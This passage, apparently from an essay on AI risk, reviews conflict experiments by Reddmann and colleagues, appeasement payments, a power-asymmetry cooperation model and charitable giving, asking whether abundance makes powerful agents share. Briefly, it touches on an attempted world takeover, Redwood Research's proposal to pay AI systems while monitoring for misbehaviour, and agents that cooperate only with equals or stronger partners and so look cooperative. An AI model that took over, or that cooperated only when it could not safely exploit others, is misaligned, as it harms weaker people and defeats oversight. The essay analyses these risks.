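| Attackers' spending on the fight, observed | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Defenders' spending on the fight, predicted | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Defenders' spending on the fight, observed | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Attackers' earnings, observed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Defenders' earnings, observed | 7.5 | 14.5 |

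People fought less fiercely when they could produce wealth. In rounds where they fought, they spent 38% of their starting units on fighting instead of 54%. But they didn't fight significantly less often, and attackers won almost as many rounds, 27% compared with 30%.

The predictions make this result less encouraging for the argument from abundance. A perfectly selfish and rational attacker would have spent almost the same amount in both versions and attacked slightly more often when production was possible. The real attackers cut their spending by more than 40%, mostly because they had been overspending when they could only fight. The option to produce seems to have reduced that overspending. An agent that had not been overspending might not have changed its behaviour much, and the argument from abundance is about agents who already pursue their goals efficiently.

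Attackers and defenders both earned about twice as much when they could produce. The gap between them grew from 8 units to 15, but attackers still earned about twice as much as defenders. Everyone was better off in absolute terms, though someone who cares about the size of the gap could see the change as a loss for the defenders.

Production was so difficult in this experiment that a defender who invested enough to produce usually had too little left to guard against a strong attack. Reddmann and colleagues calculate that if production is easy enough for defenders to do both, attackers should put less into fighting, but defenders should spend more on protection because they have more to lose. That case is closer to a world of abundance, but they did not test it on people. The consequences of a failed attack were also very mild, since the attacker lost only what it had spent in that round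 and started the next with another 20 units. A failed attempt to take over the world would probably be much worse for whoever made it.

### Paying the attacker

Reddmann describes two further experiments in which defenders could try to buy peace. Such attempts have both succeeded and failed in the past. Historians credit payments to Chinese emperors with keeping the region stable for long periods, but Britain's acceptance of Germany's claim to part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 did not prevent war.

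In the first experiment, 72 pairs played 15 rounds with 30 units each. In half of the pairs, the defender could give the attacker some units before the contest. Attackers in these pairs spent about 11 units a round on attacking, compared with 16 in the other pairs, but they won just as often. The gifts themselves don't seem to explain the lower spending, because defenders gave something in only a fifth of rounds, and attackers did not attack less in those rounds than in the others.

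Gifts went badly for many defenders who gave them. They spent less on defence after giving, perhaps because they expected gratitude or had less left. Attackers won 48% of rounds with a gift and 31% of rounds without one, and the defenders' average earnings fell from about 11 units to 6. Defenders chose when to give, so some may have done so when already in trouble. Still, the result is poor support for disarming in the hope that generosity will bring safety.

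Of the 23 attackers who received gifts, 11 attacked less afterwards and 12 attacked more. The change averaged about 7 units in both groups, so the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out in the average for all attackers.

In the second experiment, people decided in advance how they would respond to gifts of different sizes. Attackers chose to spend an average of 10.6 units on attacking if they received nothing, 11.8 after a gift of 5 units and 11.3 after a gift of 10. Only gifts of 15 or more led to much smaller attacks, perhaps partly because the defender then had little left to fight with. People who were more generous in a separate test attacked less, especially after small gifts. Reddmann kept 85 attackers' answers after removing 35 whose answers suggested they hadn't understood the task or hadn't tried, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

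A defender in the experiment handed over the units first and could not take them back if the attacker struck anyway. Redwood Research instead proposes paying AI systems continually and stopping if it catches them misbehaving, which gives a system a reason to keep the peace even if it feels no gratitude. The experiments are therefore a better warning about paying first and relying on goodwill than about Redwood's proposal. They also suggest that a payment that works on one agent may only strengthen another.

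### When one party needs the other less

In both sets of experiments, only one side could attack. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical model explores a related kind of inequality, in which both sides can help each other but one can help more. Each party can pay a cost *c* to benefit the other. The strong party provides a benefit of (1 + *α*)*b* and the weak one provides (1 − *α*)*b*, where *α* measures the difference in power. If each cooperates only as long as the other does, cooperation is stable when the chance *w* of meeting again satisfies

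$$w > \frac{c}{(1-\alpha)b}$$

Suppose helping takes 4 units from the helper. If each party can give the other 10, both have a selfish reason to cooperate only if their chance of meeting again is above 40%. If the strong party can give 15 and the weak party only 5, that chance must be above 80%. If the weak party can give only 4 or less, the strong party has no selfish reason to cooperate, however often they meet.

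As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, growth that multiplies every payoff equally leaves these thresholds unchanged. They fall a lot if the weak party can contribute more while helping it still takes few resources. If the weak party could give 5,000 units and helping it still took only 4, even a 0.1% chance of meeting again would be enough.

Colnaghi and colleagues also study a game in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. When the drivers are fairly unlikely to meet again, the most successful strategy is to cooperate with equals and stronger partners but leave the work to weaker ones. An agent that did this would look cooperative to anyone at least as strong as itself. When repeated meetings are likely enough, reciprocity towards everyone does better.

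In those simulations, each individual is sometimes strong and sometimes weak, so treating weaker partners well works like the insurance described earlier. A party that is always stronger doesn't have this reason to treat weaker ones well.

Colnaghi and colleagues cite laboratory studies that broadly agree with the model. People cooperate less when the benefits are unequal, and those with less to gain are more tempted to cheat. But in one cited experiment, cooperation increased when some players could punish more effectively than others. A powerful party might therefore support cooperation among others by enforcing rules, even if it had little to gain from trading with them.

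### How much the rich give away

Giving is a more direct test of whether abundance leads people to share with those who can't demand it. Total charitable giving in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% of national output for about half a century, although output per person has more than doubled. If extra wealth soon became almost worthless to its owners, that share might be expected to rise. The very richest may be more generous, if Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's figure for the ten richest Americans is typical.

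Even a constant share could fund a generous floor after enough growth, but who benefited would still depend on what donors cared about. Most American giving goes to churches, schools, hospitals and other causes at home, and about one dollar in 20 goes to international causes. Donors who gave equal weight to everyone's interests would probably send much more abroad, where the same money can often do more good for people who are far poorer.
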